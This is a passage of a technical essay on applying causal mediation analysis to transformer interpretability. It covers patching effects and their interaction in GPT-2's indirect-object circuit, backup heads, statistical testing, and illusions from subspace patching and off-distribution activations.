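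Two examples show what the sign of INT means. Suppose the head and the bypass each go from 0 to 1. If the score is their product, both are needed, so the PIE is 0, the NIE is 1 and INT is 1. If the score is the larger of the two, either is enough, so the PIE is 1, the NIE is 0 and INT is −1.

The choice of score also affects the curvature. Suppose a head doubles the ratio of two words' probabilities and the rest of the network triples it. From a starting ratio of 1, the four runs (neither change, the head's alone, the rest's alone, and both) give 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the PIE is 1 and the NIE is 3. On the logarithmic scale, which the logit difference uses, both effects are log 2, so the interaction is zero. Vig and colleagues scored their prompts with such a ratio, so an interaction in their units may not appear in logits.

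Some benchmarks contain almost no interaction. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from short programs so that the right answer is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these programs and found that INT was essentially zero for every component and input pair in 99 of them. A method can therefore score well on these models without being tested on the problem seen in head 9.9.

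### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by mean NIE and by mean PIE, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

| Task and baseline | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | 0.919 |
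| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Comparing years | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three random names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three random names, GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Comparing years, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the pattern to the similarity of the two prompts. Similar prompts produce small changes in the head and the bypass, and INT is at most the product of these two changes and the largest curvature. In six heads they examined, INT grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the head's activation.

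The high correlation for swapped names has a second explanation. If the two prompts in a pair switch roles, the baseline becomes the changed prompt and the score changes sign to match the new right answer. The NIE of the reversed pair is then the PIE of the original pair, and vice versa. If both orders are equally common in the dataset, the mean NIE equals the mean PIE and the mean INT is zero, even if INT is large on every pair. A high correlation under this baseline is therefore weak evidence that a head works independently of the others. The size of INT on individual pairs would be better evidence.

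The lowest correlations also need some caution. A rank correlation gives every head the same weight, and larger models have more heads with hardly any effect, whose order means little. The important heads in GPT-2 small do disagree, however, as these values for the three-name baseline show:

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
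| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Of the 144 heads, head 9.9 ranks first by PIE and twelfth by NIE, while head 9.6 ranks second by PIE and 142nd by NIE. Restoring head 9.6 on the baseline prompt (PIE) raises the score, but corrupting it on the changed prompt (NIE) also raises the score, presumably because later heads more than make up for its loss. Both effects are over 30 standard errors from zero, so two researchers using different measures could report highly significant results with opposite signs.

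Ranking by PIE causes the opposite failure. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by PIE. The three-name baseline has no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have no repetition to detect when a researcher restores them one at a time.

### Backup heads

A backup head may have no measurable effect until other heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads, which changed the logit difference by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 heads' separate effects.

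They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can miss a backup. Suppose two heads each supply 1 unit and the score cannot exceed 1. Removing either head alone changes nothing, and the slope of the score is zero, as it is for a head whose output no later layer uses. Using more prompts does not help, because the measured effect is zero. The score falls only when both heads are removed.

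Gong and colleagues' method measures the effect of ablating each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based on the intact network. Part of this success is circular, because Wang and colleagues originally picked the backups by their effect after knocking out the name movers, which is close to what the method measures. In a more informative control experiment, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing and not merely on how badly the network is disturbed.

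Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that "backup" covers at least two kinds of behaviour. When they ablated the name movers, the NIE of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, including 10.10, had about the same effect as before. The sign of INT does not separate the two kinds. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative INT but did not respond to the ablation, while head 11.2 responded most and has an INT of 0.002. INT measures how a head depends on the rest of the network as a whole, so dependence on one group of components can cancel dependence on another.

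A researcher can test whether a particular head backs up the name movers by measuring the head's effect on each prompt with and without the name movers, then applying the single-mean test to the differences.

### Heads patched together

When a researcher corrupts several heads at once, the joint effect is the sum of their NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every pair, trio and larger subset. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions. Their NIEs add up to 5.66, but corrupting all the heads together lowered the logit difference by only 4.75, so the cross-interactions sum to about −0.9.

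Surprisingly, corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone, and this held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. These heads therefore favour the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted. The difference between the two effects, −2.52, is the cross-interaction.

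Ablating components in pairs can show how they depend on each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross-interactions, meaning that removing one makes the other matter less, as we would expect of steps in a chain. Redundant components have positive cross-interactions. In the circuit for comparing years, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum.

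### When averages mislead without any noise

Links can also vary from one prompt to the next, and two separate experiments then don't measure the covariance between the two links. Fitting both equations to the same recorded prompts does not solve the problem. Suppose a head has a = 2 and b = 0 on half the prompts, and a = 0 and b = 2 on the other half, so that it mediates no effect on any prompt, and that M varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The regression with an interaction term gives a slope of 1 on the baseline prompts and 0.5 on the changed ones. The estimates are therefore a PIE of 1, an NIE of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5, although the true values are all zero. If instead both links are 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the whole effect passes through the head, but both estimated links are zero and the whole effect is estimated as direct.

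Multiplying the average effects of the two links can also give the wrong sign for the average mediated effect. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) describes a hypothetical population in which the exposure raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the average mediated effect is −0.2. This happens because the mediator lowers the outcome in the people whose mediator the exposure raises. *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) shows that such reversals and false nulls can occur even when regressions estimate each link without bias.

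Glynn suggests dividing the population into groups and estimating the indirect effect within each one. For the head that carries no effect, separate estimates for the two halves would give 2 × 0 and 0 × 2, both correctly zero. Prompts could be grouped by template, but this works only if the links are fairly constant within each group, whereas patching requires no grouping.

An average patching effect can hide wide variation across prompts. The NIE of head 9.9 is 0.294, almost 16 standard errors above zero. But its standard deviation across prompts, calculated from the published interval, is about 0.6. If the effects are roughly normal, the head lowers the score on about 31% of prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than its mean. Researchers should therefore report the spread, or the share of prompts with each sign, alongside the mean.

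### Which assumptions matter most

Textbook versions of these tests assume normal errors. This is one of their least important assumptions when the sample is large, because an average over several hundred prompts is usually close to normal even when the individual scores are not.

The exception is a score with heavy tails, meaning that a few prompts give enormous values. Suppose 400 prompts have an average effect of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, so that T_d = 4. Adding one prompt with an effect of 100 more than doubles the mean, to 0.45, but it also raises the standard deviation to about 5.1. T_d then falls to about 1.8, so the evidence for an effect is weaker even though the estimate is larger. Ratios of probabilities often have heavy tails because they have no upper limit and can grow a thousandfold when one word becomes very unlikely. The logit difference is the logarithm of the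 same ratio, so it is much less affected by extreme prompts.

Dividing by a small total effect also creates heavy tails. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score on each of two prompt pairs, whose total effects are 5 and 0.05. The normalised scores are 0.1 and 10, which average 5.05. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 1/5.05, or about 0.2, which describes the head's share much better. If total effects are spread around zero, the average of the separate ratios may not converge, however many prompts the researcher adds. A share can also exceed 100% or be negative when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In its teaching slides on mediation, Queen's University (2024) advises against using the share alone as evidence for or against mediation.

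The assumptions of linearity and no interaction matter much more for regressions than for patching. If either assumption is wrong, the regression estimate converges to a quantity that is neither the NIE nor the PIE, and more data make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Patching needs neither assumption because the network itself computes the score in each run, but researchers still have to state which condition the effect refers to.

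Independence between prompts matters for both methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compute their intervals as though the 1,000 prompt pairs were independent, but they used the dataset code of Wang and colleagues, which builds sentences from 15 templates. Treating the pairs as independent is correct for claims about sentences from those templates, but for claims about other wordings, the sample is the 15 templates.

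The false-positive rate depends on how much of the variation lies between templates. If that share is 10% and each template has about 67 prompts, the variance of the mean is about 7.6 times (1 + 66 × 0.1) what the usual formula gives, so 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. A test at the 5% level using that formula would reject a true null about 48% of the time. The joint-significance test would reach the same rate with one strong link and one absent link. At the double null, where it is usually conservative, it would still reject about 23% of the time if the two statistics were independent.

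Under this assumption, the NIE of head 9.9 would still be nearly six standard errors from zero. The PIE of head 5.5 would drop from about 2.4 standard errors to 0.9 and no longer be significant. More prompts from the same templates would barely reduce the standard errors. The researcher should either average the effects within each template and apply the t test to the 15 averages, or write more templates.

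### Removing the interaction or reporting it

A reasonable case for removing interactions is that if the effects of components add up, a researcher can describe each one separately and predict what a group will do from its members. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, train for this property. They attach a new output module to a frozen network and make the module work through labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. The training penalty includes the squared difference between the effect of switching on all the concepts together and the sum of their separate effects.

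On the aircraft task, the concepts that were present carried 94.5% of the effect on the output. When Rountree and colleagues trained the same module without the additivity penalty and the related ones, the share was 88.1%. On a driving task the shares were 89.8% and 87.5%, too close to distinguish given their margins of error. In a separate aircraft comparison, removing only the additivity penalty reduced the share from 97.3% to 94.8%. These shares do not measure additivity itself, so the evidence that the penalty removes interactions is indirect. The approach also explains the new module rather than how the original network reached its outputs.

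For an existing network, the simpler remedies hide the interaction. Under the name-swap baseline, the rankings by NIE and PIE nearly agree, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. Reporting only the PIE leaves out most of the heads that detect repetition, and reporting only the NIE ranks the name movers lower. Controlling for every interaction would require searching over combinations of components, which is impractical in a large model.

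Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report INT as a finding. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who give medical examples in which INT has a clear meaning. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer while the reflux continues but heals if it stops. The mediator matters only when the exposure is present, so the effect is all INT. High doses of radiation permanently damage the reproductive organs, and the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is all PIE. The induction heads in GPT-2 resemble the reflux case, since their output matters only when the rest of the network is also processing a repeated name.

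This is the better policy, and it takes little extra computation, since a researcher who already corrupts each head on the changed prompt needs only one more patched run per head and prompt pair to obtain the PIE and INT as well. However, INT is hard to interpret. It is positive for both induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7, but ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the first less helpful and the second less harmful. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could tell such cases apart because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by hand. In an unfamiliar circuit, a researcher can infer from a large INT that a head's effect depends on other components, but still needs experiments on groups of heads to find out which ones.

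## Intervention studies: components with many dimensions

So far M has been a single number, but head 9.9 computes 64 numbers at every word. The linear model then needs 64 equations for the mediator and 64 slopes in the equation for the outcome:

M_j = m_j + a_j·X + u_j, for j = 1 to 64

Y = c0 + cX + b_1·M_1 + … + b_64·M_64 + v

Both links are now vectors. The vector a is the shift in the head's output when the prompt changes, and b lists how much the score rises for each unit of each number. Substituting the first set of equations into the second gives the indirect effect:

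a_1·b_1 + … + a_64·b_64 = |a|·|b|·cos θ

This sum is the dot product of a and b. On the right, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them.

### Two strong links and no effect

A product of two numbers is zero only if one of them is zero, but a dot product is also zero when the vectors are at right angles. The prompt then moves the head's output in one direction while later layers read it in a perpendicular one, so the head carries nothing from input to output. This can happen even when both links are the same on every prompt, so it is a separate problem from links that vary between prompts.

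Probing and ablation can both give positive results on such a head, because neither link is zero, but they do not show whether the two directions align.

The joint-significance test loses its guarantee for the same reason. That guarantee requires at least one link to be absent whenever the null is true. Suppose a and b are each 10 standard errors long and at right angles. To test whether a is zero, the analyst adds the 64 squared t statistics and compares the sum with 83.7, the 5% cut-off of the chi-square distribution with 64 degrees of freedom. The sum averages 164, so the test almost always rejects, and so does the same test of b. The analyst therefore concludes that there is mediation in more than 99% of samples, although the indirect effect is zero.

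Exact right angles are unlikely in a trained network, but nearly right angles arise easily. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√64, or 0.125, so unrelated links would carry about an eighth of what aligned links of the same lengths would.

### Patching along a single direction

Researchers often suspect that a feature occupies one direction within a component's activation. They test this by patching only that direction (subspace patching). If v is a unit vector in that direction, the patch changes the activation by (v·a)v and leaves the part perpendicular to v unchanged. In the linear model, the score changes by (v·a)(v·b).

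Suppose a component consists of two numbers, h1 and h2. Changing the prompt moves h1 by D and never moves h2, and the output equals h2. Patching the whole component moves only h1, so the effect on the output is 0. If we instead patch only along (1, 1)/√2, the two prompts' activations differ by D/√2 in this direction, so the patch adds (D/√2)·(1, 1)/√2 = (D/2, D/2) to the activation. This changes h2, and therefore the output, by D/2.

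The patch turns a difference in h1 into a change in h2, although no prompt changes h2. Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −D/2, and the two effects add up to the true total of zero.

A search for the most effective direction will find such cases. If v lies halfway between a and b, it makes an angle of θ/2 with each, and the effect is

|a|·|b|·cos²(θ/2) = |a|·|b|·(1 + cos θ)/2

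This is the largest effect any single direction can have. It is at least as large as the effect of the whole component, |a|·|b|·cos θ, and equals it only when a and b point the same way. With the typical cosine of 0.125, the best direction appears to have 4.5 times the effect of the whole head.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. They describe a misleading direction as the sum of a disconnected part, which varies with the input but does not affect later layers, and a dormant part, which can affect later layers but hardly varies. In the two-number example, h1 is the disconnected part and h2 is the dormant part.

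The problem can easily arise in the hidden neurons of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues studied the indirect-object task with a different exposure, the order of the two names in the first clause. They examined the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had contributed little in Wang and colleagues' analysis. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed, on test sentences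 with new names and a new template. A share above 100% means that the wrong name has a higher logit on average after patching.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The unread part | 0% | 13.9% |

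Patching the learned direction in the MLP has a large effect, but patching the whole layer has almost none. Removing the unread part eliminates most of the direction's effect. If later layers responded linearly, patching everything in the MLP except the learned direction would need to have an effect of about −55% for the total to be −8%.

The residual-stream direction behaves differently. Here, "read" means read by the queries of the three name movers, which determine where those heads attend. Other heads read from the stream too, which may explain the 13.9%. Makelov and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads write to the direction, and that it has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention. However, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, the direction's effect is larger than that of the whole residual stream. The formula for the best direction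 predicts such an excess from any successful search, so the excess alone does not make a direction illusory.

A further experiment suggests that the MLP's computation hardly matters. Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP random weights, trained a direction in it, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. Patching an unused MLP between two communicating components can apparently change the behaviour as long as the MLP receives the relevant information and its output matrix can write in the right direction.

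Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. This offered a possible explanation for a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that changing a layer's weights could edit a fact even where patching gave no evidence that the layer stored it. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with interventions on one direction. Without the unread part, these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer.

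### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Their group had developed DAS, and they regard the directions it learns as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues' first objection uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third value carries the signal. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect on the output as patching the third value but leaves the third value unchanged, so that direction is the illusory one. But when Wu and colleagues split the direction of the third value into read and unread parts, the read part kept only 20% of the effect, so by this test the genuine direction would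 be an illusion too.

The genuine direction keeps 20% of the effect because its read part is shorter than the original vector. If the read part is rescaled to length 1, as is normal in subspace patching, it keeps 100%. The illusory direction then also keeps 100%, because the toy network reads only one direction and patching that direction always transfers the whole effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine one. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two in this network, though it is more informative in an MLP, where later layers read 768 dimensions.

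Wu and colleagues also note that patching the learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. In a mediation analysis with the logit difference as the outcome, a shift of 46.7% is large even if it flips few answers.

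The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only implement the rule "return the other prompt's answer" and would probably fail on new facts. This weakens the claim about factual recall but not the indirect-object result, which was evaluated on new sentences.

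The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and cancel, like the two diagonals in the two-number example. Patching the whole layer cannot distinguish two cancelling signals from no signal. They consider cancellation unlikely because the effect persists with random weights, and because the same argument would imply that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of cancelling signals. Their reasoning is persuasive, and on either view the −8% is the relevant figure for deciding whether the MLP mediates the behaviour.

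### Activations that no prompt produces

The misleading patch works by creating an activation outside the network's normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that replacing some coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three methods used on real models each moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding an average difference between classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

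Their proof implies that whole-head patching can also give a layer a combination of activations that no prompt produces, because one head's output is a subset of its layer's coordinates. The NIE still requires this combination, since Y(1, M(0)) by definition pairs the changed prompt with the head's baseline activation. In whole-head patching, the head's own output is at least one that it produces on the baseline prompt, whereas patching one direction within the head may create an output that the head never produces.

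Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. When they add the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B, the network's answer changes to A, but for one of the two class-B inputs this happens only through the third unit. The change disappears when they move the patched activation back into the natural region for class A. An experimenter who checked only the answer would have counted the original patch as a success. They stress that whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

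It is not enough to check that a patch is small. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two natural activations. In the two-number example, the patch has length D/√2, shorter than D, and yet it moves a value that never otherwise changes. A better check takes into account how much each direction normally varies. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, does so with the Mahalanobis distance:

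distance = √((m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ))

Here m is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. If h2 normally varied with a standard deviation of 0.01D, a shift of D/2 would be 50 standard deviations.

By default, the library flags any distance above 2, which is far too strict for a head. In 64 dimensions, a typical activation from a normal distribution lies at a distance of about 8, so the default would flag nearly every activation. A cut-off of about 9.1 would flag 5% of natural activations. The library also labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score, but a large effect does not show that the patch used an abnormal pathway.

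Grant and colleagues try to prevent the problem when choosing the directions. They train DAS with a loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended feature values. On a simulated task, they replaced the usual loss, which depends only on the network's output, with this one. A measure of the shift fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding the new loss to the usual one with a small weight reduced the shift while preserving accuracy. They warn that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways.

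*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary as independently as possible, without using the patching effect. In the two-number example, the coordinates along the two diagonals always vary together, so this method would not separate them. Independent subspaces can be recombined with less risk of an unnatural result, but their independence does not show that later layers use them.

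### Testing the dot product

With recorded data, the natural estimate of the indirect effect is â·b̂. He et al. extend their analysis to this case, treating several mediators as a group. The normal approximation fails only when every entry of both a and b is zero. It still holds when the vectors are non-zero and at right angles, so a test of the dot product avoids the false rejections that the joint significance test produces in that case. In their simulations, existing tests of the group effect kept their level whenever some entry was non-zero, but were too conservative when every entry was zero.

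A large-sample calculation shows that this conservativeness is milder when M is 64 numbers than when it is one. Suppose the estimation errors are uncorrelated and each entry is measured in standard errors. (Under the linear model with constant error variance, such coordinates always exist and leave the dot product unchanged.) The variance of â·b̂ is |a|² + |b|² + 64, but Sobel's formula estimates it as |â|² + |b̂|², which averages |a|² + |b|² + 128. At the double null the estimate is about twice the true variance, so the test statistic's standard deviation is about 0.71 instead of 1. The test rejects about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.009% when M is a single number.

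Subtracting 64 from the estimated variance removes this bias. A sum of 64 products is also close to normal, so the corrected test has a size of about 5% both at the double null and away from it. The same correction fails for a single number, because the corrected variance, T_a² + T_b² − 1, is negative 39% of the time at the double null.

The corrected test still has little power against poorly aligned links. If both vectors are 10 standard errors long with a cosine of 0.125, the dot product is 12.5 and its standard deviation is about 16, so the test detects the effect only about 12% of the time. It almost always detects the effect when vectors of the same length are aligned.

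He and colleagues also extend their adaptive bootstrap to the group effect. The extended test treats both vectors as zero when every individual t statistic is below the threshold, which is again 9.2 for 1,000 prompts. Suppose b is zero and every entry of a is three standard errors from zero. The vector a is then 24 standard errors long, but no entry comes near the threshold, so the test treats a as zero and rejects a true null about 53% of the time. Rotating the coordinates so that a lies along one axis doesn't change the effect, but the t statistic along that axis is about 24 and the problem disappears. The test's decision therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

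A researcher studying a whole MLP may have fewer prompts than neurons, which makes ordinary regression impossible. *Testing High-Dimensional Mediation Effect with Arbitrary Exposure-Mediator Coefficients* (2023) develops for this case a test of the overall effect that remains valid when both vectors are zero. Like every regression method, it needs the recorded data to be free of confounding.

Patching the whole component avoids these difficulties. The single-mean test works for a vector as it does for a single number, and its result is the same in any coordinates. A t test on a learned direction would not avoid the difficulties. In the two-number example, a researcher with enough fresh prompts could confirm an effect of D/2 to any desired certainty, because that patch does change the output.

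### Do neurons or features restore the scalar case?

One could instead test each number in the component separately, but the result can depend on the choice of coordinates. Shi and colleagues test biological mediators separately, partly because opposing effects can cancel in the total. But the 64 numbers inside an attention head have no individual identity, because rotating them and reversing the rotation in the matrix that multiplies them leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the two-number example, neither h1 nor h2 mediates anything, but after a 45-degree rotation both coordinates do, with effects of D/2 and −D/2.

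Neurons in an MLP are better defined, because the network applies its non-linear function to each one separately and a rotation would change the result. A neuron's activation is a single number, so in the linear model its effect is zero only if one of its links is zero, and the joint-significance guarantee holds again. But a conclusion about a neuron does not extend to its layer. If two neurons both rise by 1, and later layers add the first and subtract the second, their individual effects are 1 and −1 and their combined effect is zero.

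Neurons may also be the wrong units. Mueller and colleagues point out that the features a network uses may not line up with its neurons, and that finding other directions requires an additional tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. The boundaries of a component can matter too. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order in each head of layer 8 separately, patching flipped about 0% of predictions, compared with about 48% for the output of all the heads together. Counting flips misses contributions too small to change a prediction, but the signal is clearly spread over several heads.

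A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus a remainder. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight, a single number, is called its strength. In the linear model, a feature with direction w whose strength rises by s contributes s·(w·b) to the effect. The contributions of all the features and the remainder add up to a·b, so each feature is a scalar mediator whose contribution is one term in that sum.

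Sparsity gives some reason to prefer one dictionary over another. In the two-number example, a dictionary containing h1 can describe the change with that feature alone, which has no effect on the output, whereas a dictionary of the two diagonals needs both its features. But sparsity measures how compactly a dictionary describes the activations, and later layers may depend on other directions.

There is also no single correct dictionary. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Some of the larger one's features also broke down into combinations of the smaller one's features. The candidates to test therefore depend on the size of the dictionary, and the answer for any one of them may too.

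The values researchers assign to features raise a separate problem. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. To estimate an NIE, the researcher should move a feature only between the values it takes on the two prompts and keep the autoencoder's remainder in place, so that reconstruction errors do not affect the result. Patching the remainder and the whole component on the same prompts then shows how much of the effect the features do not explain.
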